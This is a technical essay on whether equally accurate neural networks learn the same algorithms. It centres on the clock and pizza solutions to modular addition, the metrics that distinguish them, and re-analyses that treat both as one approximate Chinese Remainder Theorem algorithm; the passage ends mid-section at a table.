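# Different Algorithms in Equally Accurate Neural Networks, and What They Show About Universal Features

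## Universal features, natural kinds and what could count against them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by finding the computations inside it. People choose how a network learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*), so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out. The work is slow, and they often study a single small network and hope that the result holds for others. Whether it does depends on whether networks that learn the same task learn it in the same way.

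Equally accurate networks sometimes appear to use different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59, which is like adding hours on a clock face with 59 hours. Two kinds of network both reached perfect accuracy. According to Zhong and colleagues' analysis, one kind added two angles (the "clock" solution) and the other averaged two points on a circle (the "pizza" solution). A researcher who used a study of a clock network to explain a pizza network would therefore explain it wrongly, and comparing the networks' accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

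Researchers do rely on siblings in this way. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, wanted to test Anthropic's claims about the inner workings of its language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They had no access to that model's internals, so they studied the publicly available Llama 3.1-8B and openly assumed that the results would be indicative of Claude 3 Sonnet. Their findings were partly unfavourable, and how strongly they count against Anthropic's claims depends on that assumption.

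### Features, circuits and the path from input to answer

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, usually as a direction or a low-dimensional shape in its activations (the numbers its units produce for a given input). A circuit is a part of a network, including its weights (the connection strengths that training adjusts), that computes something identifiable from features. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes an example of both in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some of its units respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each unit to one orientation. These units take their input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, and the positive weights between the two layers lie along a curve. At each point on that curve, a short tangent piece in the right direction excites the later unit, and a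 piece that runs the opposite way inhibits it. Olah and colleagues set such weights by hand and got a fair imitation of the original detectors.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses of the word "feature": a single neuron, a direction in activation space, a node in a circuit, and an element that a sparse autoencoder extracts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations up into many parts that are rarely active. The choice of definition affects any comparison between networks. Two networks can have the same direction spread over different neurons, in which case a search for matching directions will find it but a search for matching neurons will not.

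Most of the evidence about divergent solutions comes from networks small enough to describe in full. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained one whose tasks included addition modulo 113. The network stores a learned list of 256 numbers for each possible first input *a*, and another for each possible second input *b*. These lists are the embeddings. A weight matrix maps the two embeddings together onto 128 hidden units, so that each unit receives a contribution from *a* plus a contribution from *b*. The unit passes this sum through a nonlinearity, the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A last matrix combines the 128 results into 113 logits. A logit is the score that a network gives to one possible answer before a further function turns the scores into probabilities, and the answer with the highest logit is the network's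 answer. In symbols,

logits = *U* · ReLU(*A*[*a*] + *B*[*b*]),

where *A*[*a*] and *B*[*b*] are the two contributions to the hidden units and *U* is the last matrix.

A network cannot solve modular addition without the ReLU. If the ReLU were removed, every logit would be a term that depends on *a* alone plus a term that depends on *b* alone. For any two answers *c* and *c′*, the pairs that sum to *c* include each value of *a* once and each value of *b* once, and so do the pairs that sum to *c′*. Adding up the logit of *c* minus the logit of *c′* over either set of pairs would therefore give the same total. But in a correct network, that total must be positive over the first set and negative over the second. The network must therefore do some of the computation with the nonlinearity, and there is more than one way to do that.

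Training starts from random weights and may also present the data in random order. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices. Two runs with the same code, data and seed produce the same network, apart from small hardware effects. A different seed gives different starting weights and may give a different trained network.

### The universality hypothesis

Interpretability researchers generally work on the assumptions that activations encode the variables of a computation, called features, that successive layers combine these features in circuits, and that the circuits together implement algorithms that people can at least partly understand (*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, 2026). All three could be true of every network even if no two networks shared any features, circuits or algorithms. The universality hypothesis is the further claim that different networks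 trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits.

In an early test, *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of one image classifier that differed only in their random initialisation. The copies reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%, and Li and colleagues asked whether they had also learned the same features. They counted learning as convergent if the networks' features matched one by one, or if groups of features spanned the same low-dimensional space. They paired each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activations correlated with it most closely. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3, even though several units could share a partner. So a core of features recurred, while some features appeared in only one network. When Li and colleagues made every unit take a different partner,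 some matches became much worse. They suggested that this could be harmless, because one network might use six units to cover the space of human faces where another uses five. The sixth unit would then have no partner, although both networks represent faces.

Olah and colleagues made a broader claim, that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They had found curve detectors in four image networks of different design, and a couple of low-level features that also formed in networks trained on a different collection of photographs. They called this evidence anecdotal and the claim deliberately speculative. They also pointed out a gap in correlation studies like that of Li and colleagues, which is that different features can correlate closely over a set of photographs, as a unit that responds to fur texture and a unit that responds to a dog's body will.

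Chughtai and colleagues split the universality hypothesis into a strong and a weak version. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all similarly trained networks. Weak universality is the claim that networks draw on a common family of solutions, but which members of the family a given network uses is somewhat arbitrary. Their experiments favoured the weak version. In their main network they found only two of the six circuits that could solve its task, and they saw more of the family only when they examined many other networks. Understanding one network well is enough only if strong universality holds. Otherwise, a researcher needs a catalogue of the family and a test to identify which members a particular network contains.

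Other writers use the same labels for different claims. Ronge and colleagues follow a review by Bereska and Gavves, in which weak universality means that features depend on task, data and architecture, and that networks converge on similar features given those constraints. Two networks that differ only in seed should then learn similar features, but this does not follow from Chughtai and colleagues' definition of weak universality. Neither definition gives much support to using Llama in place of Claude, since the two models come from different developers and were trained on different data. On Chughtai and colleagues' definition, a feature in Llama shows at most what Claude might contain. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that process program code, makes the related criticism that most of the literature treats universality as a single yes-or-no question, when it is several questions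 with different answers.

### Three levels of comparison

Two networks can be alike in the function they compute, the algorithm they use to compute it, or the way their weights implement that algorithm.

Two networks compute the same function if they give the same output for every input. Addition modulo 59 has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 inputs, so a researcher can check them all. But "the same output" may mean the same top answer or the same logits, and clock and pizza networks give the same answers with different logits. Nobody can check every input to a language model, and a test set covers only a sample.

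An algorithm is the series of steps between input and output. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a clear case of one function with several algorithms. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers from 1 to 10 contains each number exactly once. One can sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, …, 10, or look for duplicates, since a list without duplicates must contain all ten numbers. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures by hand, four that sort and two that look for duplicates by counting, and generated 100 networks for each. All 600 networks scored at least 96%. They then measured, from 0 to 1, how hard it is to distinguish two procedures using the networks' internal representations. Different sorting procedures averaged 0.43 against one another and 0.01 against the counting procedures, so on this measure sameness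 of algorithm is a matter of degree. Because Sun and Toneva built the differences in, the experiment shows that their measure detects known differences, but it gives no evidence that training produces such differences.

Sun and Toneva also applied the measure to trained language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that Pythia models of all sizes use one circuit for this task and that two GPT-2 models use another. The scores were consistent with those findings, averaging 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. However, two of the cross-family pairs scored higher than expected, and they could not explain why. On this task, then, findings from a small Pythia model apply fairly well to a large one but poorly to GPT-2.

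Implementation is the level of the weights themselves, where two separately trained networks hardly ever match. One reason, given by Li and colleagues, is that reordering the units in a layer, and their outgoing weights to match, leaves the network's computation unchanged. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) extends the point from reordering to rotation. On its account, two networks trained from different seeds have the same features if some rotation of the activation space lines up their feature directions, even though their weights differ. If so, tools that read activations should transfer between seeds better than tools that read weights, once the rotation is corrected for. The supporting data come from a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70m, a very small language model, so it is still unclear whether the same holds for larger models.

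Most of the later disagreement is about where to draw the line between algorithm and implementation. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) give the example of breadth-first search, a method that visits all the neighbours of a starting point before going further. One programmer may write it with a linked list and another with a queue, and the compiled code will differ a good deal, but the algorithm is the same. McCracken and colleagues regard clock and pizza as two such versions of one algorithm. The difficulty is deciding how abstract a description may be. Every network that adds correctly "implements addition", so universality is true but uninformative at a coarse enough level, while at the level of raw weights it is false for nearly every pair of networks. A claim of universality is informative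 only if it specifies the level of description, and if the shared description at that level predicts things about a network that its accuracy does not.

### The natural-kind reading and two answers to divergence

A natural kind is a grouping that reflects the structure of the world and supports inference from observed members to new ones. Gold is a stock example: a chemist who has measured the melting point of one pure sample knows it for the next. On the natural-kind reading of universality, learned features are also natural kinds. If curve detectors form in many independently trained networks, then on this view they reflect a real structure in images rather than an accident of one model, and what a researcher learns about them in one network will hold in the next. Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table of visual features" if universality proved true in its strongest sense. Chughtai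 and colleagues rejected strong universality but still hoped for such a table.

Networks that researchers call independently trained usually share an architecture, a training method and a dataset, so a feature may recur because of any of these. Olah and colleagues reported that a few features recur across several architectures and two collections of photographs, which is better evidence of universality than recurrence across random seeds.

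If equally accurate networks turn out to work differently, this may refute the view that features are natural kinds, because features would then be by-products of particular training runs. Alternatively, training may have several attractors, which are solutions, or sets of equivalent solutions, that it reaches from many starting points. The clock and pizza algorithms would then be two kinds, much as diamond and graphite are two forms of carbon, and a network would belong to one or the other, or contain some of each.

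The two answers lead to different predictions. If features are accidents, training more networks should keep producing new solutions, and one fact about a network's solution should reveal little about the rest of it. If there are attractors, the list of solutions should stop growing after enough runs, and the same ones should recur at fairly steady rates. Knowing which solution a network has reached should also help predict other things about it, such as which inputs it will be least certain about.

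Researchers disagree about how much a refutation of universality would harm circuits research. Olah and colleagues thought the research could survive, but would have to focus on a handful of socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, are more pessimistic. They argue that if small networks can learn circuits with nothing in common for the same task, a large language model may hold many unrelated circuits for that task at once, and searching for them could become combinatorially hard.

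### What a study varies

Two reported solutions can differ because of the seed, the architecture and hyperparameters (settings people choose before training, such as layer width), or the analyst's method. Each source of difference supports different conclusions, and a single paper often mixes these sources.

The most direct test of strong universality is to vary only the random seed. Chughtai and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same task from 50 seeds, and the networks learned different solutions from the same family. Task, data and architecture together therefore do not determine the solution.

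Zhong and colleagues mainly varied the network's architecture. They changed the width of the layers and introduced an "attention rate" between 0 and 1, which sets how much a transformer uses its learned attention (the mechanism by which it weighs one position in the input against another) instead of a constant pattern. Clock solutions dominated at high attention rates and pizza solutions at low ones. This is good evidence that architecture influences which solution a network learns. It is weaker evidence against strong universality, because that claim covers only networks trained in similar ways, and it is reasonable to doubt that a transformer with its learned attention switched off is similar to an ordinary one.

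Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied a different method to the same trained weights. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and collected all the neurons that share a frequency, the integer that sets how many steps round the circle separate consecutive numbers. When they analysed each collection as a single object, the two networks looked nearly identical. The reanalysis does not settle by itself which description of the networks is better, because a coarse method can hide a real difference and a fine one can exaggerate a trivial one.

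## Clock and pizza: two solutions to modular addition

The names "clock" and "pizza" come from a comparison of two small networks that differ in one component. Zhong and colleagues trained both to compute (*a* + *b*) mod 59. Each is a one-layer transformer that looks up an embedding of 128 numbers for each input, sends the two embeddings through an attention layer and then a layer of 512 ReLU units, and turns the result into 59 logits. Model B has ordinary attention, whose weights depend on the inputs. In Model A, every attention weight is fixed at 1, so the attention layer can only add up linear functions of the two embeddings. Both networks have the same layer sizes and were trained the same way, with 20,000 passes through 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs, and tested on the remaining 20%.

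Model A learned the pizza solution and Model B learned the clock solution. One sentence midway through the paper swaps the two labels, but every measurement in the paper fits the assignment given here.

The two networks represent their inputs in the same way. A principal component is a direction along which a set of points varies strongly. When Zhong and colleagues plotted the 59 embeddings along pairs of principal components, the points formed a circle in both models. In one such plane, the network represents the number *a* as the point

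*E*(*a*) = (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), with *w* = 2π*k*/59,

where *k* is the frequency. Because 59 is prime, the 59 numbers take 59 different places on the circle at any frequency. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies, each in its own plane. Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The clock and the pizza differ in what the network does with these points.

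### The clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues found the clock algorithm in transformers that add modulo 113. (Grokking is a sudden improvement on test inputs long after a network has fitted its training data.) They called the algorithm Fourier multiplication, and Zhong and colleagues named it the clock.

A clock network adds the angles of the two points. It stores only sines and cosines, not the angles themselves, but the standard identities for the sum of two angles are enough:

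cos *w*(*a*+*b*) = cos *wa* · cos *wb* − sin *wa* · sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a*+*b*) = sin *wa* · cos *wb* + cos *wa* · sin *wb*

These are the coordinates of the point for *a* + *b*. The wrap-around at 59 needs no step of its own, because a full turn brings the point back to where it was. To score a candidate answer *c*, the network takes the dot product of this point with the point for *c*, which means that it multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results:

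logit(*c*) = cos *w*(*a*+*b*) · cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a*+*b*) · sin *wc* = cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*).

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the correct answer. On a 12-hour dial with *k* = 1, the number 8 lies at 240° and 6 at 180°. These angles add up to 420°, which is 60° past a full turn, and 2 lies at 60°.

With one circle, the best wrong answer has a logit of cos(2π/59), about 0.994, against 1 for the right answer. More circles widen this gap because the closest wrong answers are different on each circle. They differ from the right answer by 7 on a circle of frequency 17, by 20 on frequency 3, and by 4 on frequency 44. If a network added the three cosines with equal weight, the right answer would score 3 and no other answer would score more than about 1.94.

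The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in its logits. To check that the network depended on these frequencies, they deleted parts of the logits and measured the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably. Deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the rest was noise. They found broadly similar results in networks with other seeds, sizes and prime numbers.

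The hard part of the clock algorithm is computing products such as cos *wa* · cos *wb*, which multiply a quantity that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. A layer that only adds cannot do this. Ordinary attention can, because it multiplies the vector it reads from a position by a weight that depends on the inputs. Model A's attention layer has no such weights, yet the network performs modular addition perfectly.

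### The pizza

A pizza network averages the two points, so it works inside the circle and not on its rim. The formulas for sums of sines and cosines give the average as

(*E*(*a*) + *E*(*b*))/2 = cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) · (cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2)).

The part in the outer brackets is a direction at half the angle of the sum. The number in front of it depends only on the difference between *a* and *b*, and can be positive or negative. So the averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, some on each side of the centre. The area around that line forms two opposite slices of the pizza, and the network has to determine which pair of slices contains the average.

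It therefore has to double the angle and ignore the sign, and absolute values do both at once. Write *t* for the half-angle *w*(*a*+*b*)/2. The distances of the average from the vertical and horizontal axes are the absolute values of its two coordinates:

|cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| · |cos *t*| and |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| · |sin *t*|.

Subtracting one from the other leaves the factor |cos *t*| − |sin *t*|, which is a good approximation of cos 2*t*. Both functions equal 1 at 0°, 0 at 45° and −1 at 90°, both repeat every 180°, and they never differ by more than about 0.17. Since 2*t* is *w*(*a*+*b*), the subtraction gives approximately

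|cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| · cos *w*(*a*+*b*).

The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives the matching sine. A ReLU layer produces absolute values easily, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The last step is the same as in the clock, a dot product with the point for *c*:

logit(*c*) ≈ |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| · cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*).

The network never multiplies a term that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. Avoiding this multiplication introduces an extra factor, |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)|, which weakens the signal for some pairs.

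For example, on a 12-hour dial, the average of the points for 8 and 6 lies at 210°, at 0.87 of the radius, with coordinates (−0.75, −0.43). The difference of the absolute values is 0.32, and the same calculation with turned axes gives 0.61. The point (0.32, 0.61) lies at about 63°, and the nearest number on the dial is 2, at 60°. The pair 1 + 1 also gives 2. Its average lies at 30°, directly opposite 210°, and doubling either angle gives 60°.

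| Sum on a 12-hour dial | Answer | Direction of the average | Pizza factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 2 | 30° | 1.00 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 210° | 0.87 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | none (at the centre) | 0 |
| 2 + 8 | 10 | none (at the centre) | 0 |

The signal for 10 + 3 is less than a third as strong as for 8 + 6, though it still points to the right answer. The pizza algorithm can't solve 1 + 7 or 2 + 8. In each pair, the two numbers lie opposite each other, so both averages fall on the centre and can't distinguish an answer of 8 from an answer of 10. The clock algorithm handles these pairs as easily as any others, since 30° + 210° is 240° and 60° + 240° is 300°.

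The factor can also arise from other arrangements of ReLU units. Zhong and colleagues proved that any function that treats *a* and *b* alike and is a linear combination of cos *wa*, sin *wa*, cos *wb* and sin *wb* can be written as cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) times some function of *a* + *b*. For this reason they define the pizza by the pattern in its logits and not by the circuit that produces it. A network could also score *c* more directly, with the absolute value of the dot product between the average and a point at half the angle of *c*, but they rarely saw trained networks do so. The trained circuits are messier than the derivation. In one pizza network that they analyzed weight by weight, 44 hidden units served a single circle, each with its own mixture of the two coordinates, but the combined output was still very close to a cosine of twice the angle of the average.

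### How several circles repair the blind spots

Since 59 is odd, no two numbers lie exactly opposite each other on a circle, but some pairs come close, and their pizza factor is only about 0.03. On Model A's circle of frequency 17, these are the pairs whose numbers differ by 26 or 33. On frequency 3 they differ by 10 or 49, and on frequency 44 by 2 or 57. When two numbers differ by 26, the circles of frequency 3 and 44 have factors of about 0.53 and 0.34, so they can supply the answer when the frequency 17 circle fails.

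Zhong and colleagues tested this with circle isolation. They kept only some principal components of the embeddings, set the rest to zero, and ran the network with its other weights unchanged. With one circle left, Model A got 32.8% of the pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of *a* − *b*, as the pizza formula predicts. With the six largest components, which make up three circles, it got 91.4% right. Model B reached 100% with six components, and its accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*.

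Model A also has three fainter circles, and with all six it reached 100%. Each faint circle has twice the frequency of one of the main circles, so numbers that lie almost opposite each other on the main circle are close together on the faint one. Zhong and colleagues call these circles accompanying pizzas, although they work differently. Averaging two points on the faint circle and taking the dot product with the point for *c* on the main one, with the sign reversed, gives

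−cos *w*(*a*−*b*) · cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*),

where *w* belongs to the main circle. For opposite numbers the first part is 1, so the faint circle has its full strength exactly where the main circle has none. For equal numbers the first part is −1, and the faint circle counts against the right answer. This formula explained about 97% of the variance in the logits when Zhong and colleagues isolated the faint circles. It contains no absolute value. It is a term in *a* plus a term in *b*, and a network cannot solve modular addition with such terms alone. The three faint circles on their own got 16.7% of the pairs right.

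Removing the faint circles from the fully trained Model A lowered its accuracy only to 99.7%. (That is higher than the 91.4% above, presumably because this test left the small remaining components of the embeddings in place.) The faint circles matter more early in training. In another network without attention, after 600 passes through the data, removing one of them lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the faint circles form to compensate for inputs that the main circles handle poorly, and that weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training, later removes most of their effect. Half of the circles in Model A contribute almost nothing to its answers, so looking at the embeddings alone can be misleading.

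### Two metrics for telling them apart

The dial example suggests a simple test. For the correct answer, *c* equals *a* + *b*, so the clock's logit is 1 for every pair, while the pizza's is |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| and varies with the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues turned this into a metric that they call distance irrelevance. For each of the 59 possible differences, take the 59 pairs that have it, and compute the standard deviation of their correct logits. Average the 59 results, and divide by the standard deviation of the correct logits over all 3,481 pairs:

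distance irrelevance = (average over *d* of the standard deviation of *L*(*a*, *a*+*d*)) / (standard deviation of all *L*(*a*, *b*)),

where *L*(*a*, *b*) is the correct logit for the pair. If the difference between the inputs completely determines the correct logit, the result is 0. If the difference has no bearing on it, the result is close to 1. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

A perfect clock would have no score, because its correct logits would all be equal and the ratio would be zero divided by zero. Model B's 0.85 therefore describes how its logits deviate from the clock formula. After circle isolation, Zhong and colleagues found that these deviations vary with the sum *a* + *b*, a pattern the formula does not predict. They suspect that the last step, which compares the result with each candidate answer, is imprecise.

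The other metric, gradient symmetricity, measures how similarly the two inputs affect the output. The gradient of the logit for a candidate answer *c* with respect to the embedding of *a* is a vector that shows how the logit responds to small changes in that embedding. The metric is the cosine similarity between this vector and the corresponding gradient for *b*, averaged over 100 random choices of *a*, *b* and *c*. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the logits depend only on the sum of the embeddings, as in the pizza, the two gradients are identical and the score is 1. For the clock formula, the gradient is (cos *w*(*c*−*b*), sin *w*(*c*−*b*)) for *a* and (cos *w*(*c*−*a*), sin *w*(*c*−*a*)) for *b*. Their similarity is cos *w*(*a*−*b*), which averages to zero over all pairs. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%, so Model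 B is far from a pizza but also well above the score of zero expected from a textbook clock.

Model A's high gradient symmetricity comes largely from its architecture. With constant attention, the ReLU layer receives a function of the sum of the two embeddings, plus a direct copy of the second embedding that bypasses the attention layer. If that copy has little influence, the gradients will be nearly symmetric whatever the network has learned. Zhong and colleagues therefore use gradient symmetricity only to rule out the clock, and treat distance irrelevance as the decisive evidence for the pizza.

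They also compared the two formulas with Model A's logits. With each main circle isolated in turn, the pizza formula explained between 99.18% and 99.28% of the variance in all 205,379 logits, and the clock formula between 75.38% and 75.62%. The two formulas share the term cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*), which the pizza formula multiplies by a |cos| factor. The average of |cos| over a full turn is 2/π, or 0.64, and the average of its square is 0.5, so the clock formula explains 0.64²/0.5, or about 81%, of the variance of a perfect pizza. The 75% measured for Model A is close to that, so it need not mean that the model is partly a clock. McCracken and colleagues count the two as versions of one algorithm, and the overlap between the formulas makes that less strange than the names suggest. But the roughly one fifth of a perfect pizza's variance that the clock formula misses is the part that predicts which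 input pairs will be hard for a network.

The cut-off between the two is not precise. Zhong and colleagues report that distance irrelevance is typically 0 to 0.4 for a pizza and 0.4 to 1 for a clock, but they draw the boundary between the two kinds of network at 0.6. A network at 0.5 would be a clock by the first standard and a pizza by the second. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) adopted the 0.6 boundary in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. They trained fully connected ReLU networks without attention to add modulo 31, using a range of learning rules. The networks that generalised scored around 0.98, so by this test none was a pizza.

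The way the networks of Sager and colleagues receive their inputs probably explains why they did not become pizzas even though they lack attention. They take *a* and *b* in separate input slots, while Model A's ReLU layer takes their sum. Zhong and colleagues had made the same comparison in a side experiment with four kinds of network without attention. The kind with concatenated inputs had very high distance irrelevance and was more often non-circular, unlike an otherwise identical kind with added inputs. One circular network with concatenated inputs had logits similar but not identical to a clock's, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain. High distance irrelevance is therefore good evidence against a pizza, but it does not establish that a network multiplies using attention, as Model B does.

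### From one solution to the other

Two networks cannot show where the change from pizza to clock happens. To find out, Zhong and colleagues varied the attention rate α, which mixes the two kinds of attention:

attention used = α · (learned attention) + (1 − α) · (constant attention).

The network is Model A when the attention rate α is 0 and Model B when α is 1. The experiments used many one-layer networks of width 128, each with an attention rate drawn at random between 0 and 1. A further set also drew the width at random between 32 and 512, and another used networks with two to four layers. The main results include only networks that reached 100% accuracy on the test pairs and had circular embeddings.

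At width 128, networks changed clearly from pizzas to clocks as the attention rate α rose. When the width also varied, the boundary between the two was almost a straight line, and wider networks needed a higher α to become clocks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the linear layers dominate in wide networks and favour the pizza, because linear layers gain capacity with width while an attention weight remains a single number.

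If this is right, a wide enough network should sometimes learn the pizza algorithm even with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues trained networks of width 1,024 with α = 1 and "after several tries" found one that did, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. This is a better test than the sweep because it extends the trend to a width they had not used to find it. But they do not report how many tries this took, so one cannot tell how often such networks learn the pizza algorithm. The example does show that one cannot infer a network's algorithm from the presence of attention.

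Pizzas, clocks and a transition between them still appeared when Zhong and colleagues replaced the ReLU with GeLU (a smoother function), gave the two inputs separate embeddings, or added an equals sign to the input. Even with separate embeddings, the network often aligned the two sets of points.

*The Clock and the Pizza* describes the transition between the two algorithms as sharp in one place and continuous in another. The second passage suggests that networks near the boundary may be hybrids, in which some circles work as clocks and others as pizzas. This is plausible, since the circles occupy separate planes and need not all do the same thing. However, the paper does not analyze the mechanism of a hybrid network, and a middling score on either metric could also come from a single imprecise mechanism. There is some related evidence from a network with ordinary attention, where a pizza-like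 pattern appeared in the logits early in training and gradually faded. A network may therefore pass through something close to one solution on its way to the other.

### Solutions without circles

Most of the networks in the sweep used neither the clock nor the pizza, although accounts of this work usually mention only those two algorithms. Zhong and colleagues measured how much of each of the first four principal components of a network's embeddings a single frequency accounts for, and called the average of the four shares the network's circularity. They counted a network as circular if its circularity was at least 99.5%, and Models A and B both reach about 99.8%. Only 34.31% of the trained one-layer transformers met this threshold, as did 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of those with two, three and four layers.

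The embeddings of the other networks took different shapes. In one example, the first principal component arranged the numbers along a line. In another, the first three components traced a looping curve similar to a Lissajous figure (the pattern that oscillations at different rates draw together). Networks with non-circular embeddings also appeared in the one-layer sweep at low attention rates. Zhong and colleagues left analyzing these networks' algorithms for future work, so the study does not establish whether they contain one further algorithm, several, or unrecognized versions of the clock and the pizza.

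The low percentages probably make the networks look more varied than they are. The 99.5% threshold is strict enough to exclude a network with slightly noisy circles. It would also exclude a network with two circles of equal size, because principal component analysis could mix the two frequencies within each component. Zhong and colleagues do not report how many networks failed for these reasons. Even so, their boundary between clock and pizza, and the claim that transformers learn modular addition by one or the other, apply only to the networks that passed, which are about a third of the one-layer networks and about a tenth of the deeper ones.

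### Architecture and seeds

The sweep is good evidence about architecture because Zhong and colleagues drew each network's attention rate at random, so it had no systematic connection with the starting weights or anything else that varied. When the solution changes reliably with the attention rate, the rate must be the cause. The filter weakens this evidence a little because it removed non-circular networks after training, and those were more common in some parts of the sweep than in others. But it would take an odd coincidence for the filter to produce the whole boundary, and the pizza solution at width 1,024 is hard to explain that way.

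The sweep cannot isolate the effect of the seed, because every network had its own attention rate as well as its own random start. Isolating it would require many networks with the same attention rate and width that differ only in their seeds. Zhong and colleagues mention in their abstract that initialisation can change the algorithm. Their several tries at width 1,024 suggest this too, since the same design apparently produced a pizza on some attempts and not on others, but this evidence is anecdotal and lacks a count. Near the boundary, where both solutions appear, the seed may well determine which one a network learns, but the sweep does not show how often.

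Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues ran part of the missing experiment. They trained 703 networks for each of four architectures on addition modulo 59, including one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention, and computed both metrics for every network. They averaged gradient symmetricity over every combination of *a*, *b* and *c* instead of a sample of 100. Training settings were fixed within each architecture, so the differences between its networks come from the random choices in training. The networks with constant attention scored close to those whose ReLU layer receives the plain sum of the embeddings. Those with ordinary attention ranged from pizza-like scores almost to the scores of networks that take their inputs side by side. The two attention groups overlapped substantially. Gradient symmetricity separated them better than the other metric, but neither metric separated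 them in every case.

With ordinary attention, changing only the seed can greatly shift a network's scores on the metrics Zhong and colleagues used to tell a clock from a pizza. The two architectures are harder to compare, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used different learning rates and weight decay for each, and these settings also differ from those in the original sweep. Networks with different scores also need not use different algorithms. The scores are spread out with no obvious gap, and the two metrics may reflect a difference of degree within a single mechanism.

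## Re-analyses that find one algorithm behind clock and pizza

A team argues in two peer-reviewed papers that clock and pizza networks run the same algorithm. McCracken and colleagues describe it as an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a classical result about remainders. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare the shapes that whole groups of neurons form in the two kinds of network. Both arguments depend on a claim about the inputs to the ReLU layer.

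### Simple neurons

The number that enters a neuron's ReLU is its pre-activation. McCracken and colleagues call a neuron simple if its pre-activation has, up to scaling, the form

cos(*wa* + φ₁) + cos(*wb* + φ₂), with *w* = 2π*k*/*n*,

where *n* is the modulus, *k* is the neuron's frequency, and the phases φ₁ and φ₂ are angles that determine which values of *a* and *b* excite the neuron most. The weights from the neuron to the logits follow a wave of the same frequency, cos(*wc* + φ₁ + φ₂). A neuron that responds most to *a* = 5 and *b* = 9 therefore gives the most support to the answer 14.

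A simple neuron adds a term in *a* to a term in *b* and never multiplies them. In the clock that Zhong and colleagues describe, attention multiplies the inputs before the ReLU layer receives them. If the neurons of clock networks are simple, that description is wrong.

To test the claim, McCracken and colleagues trained networks of one to four layers with a wide range of learning rates and weight decays, using ten seeds for each combination. They fitted waves to the neurons, replaced the real pre-activations with the fitted waves, and checked whether the network still got every pair right. It did across a large part of the settings. In networks without attention, sums of waves in *a* and waves in *b* were enough at every layer. In transformers they were enough only in the first layer, and later layers also needed terms in cos *w*(*a*+*b*), which involve a product.

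There are exceptions even in the first layer. Narrow networks often have neurons with a faint second frequency, which fades as the layer gets wider. In networks without attention that added modulo 91, about a quarter of the runs contained some neurons that mixed several multiples of one frequency. These neurons seem to matter little, since deleting a whole cluster of them from one closely examined network barely changed its accuracy.

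### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

The Chinese Remainder Theorem lets us recover a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 (7 × 13) leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17, 24 or a later number in that series. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 or a later number in that series. Only 10 is in both, so the number is 10. Each series is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder.

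A wave can pick out a coset. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, because 11 × 6 = 66. A neuron with this frequency responds the same way to 0, 6, 12 and 60, because its response depends only on a number's remainder on division by 6. Modulo 67, the wave doesn't repeat exactly within the 67 numbers, because 67 is prime. But moving six numbers along still takes the wave through 66/67 of a full turn, almost back to where it started.

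| Input *a* | Frequency 11, modulo 66 | Frequency 11, modulo 67 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.996 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.982 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.892 |
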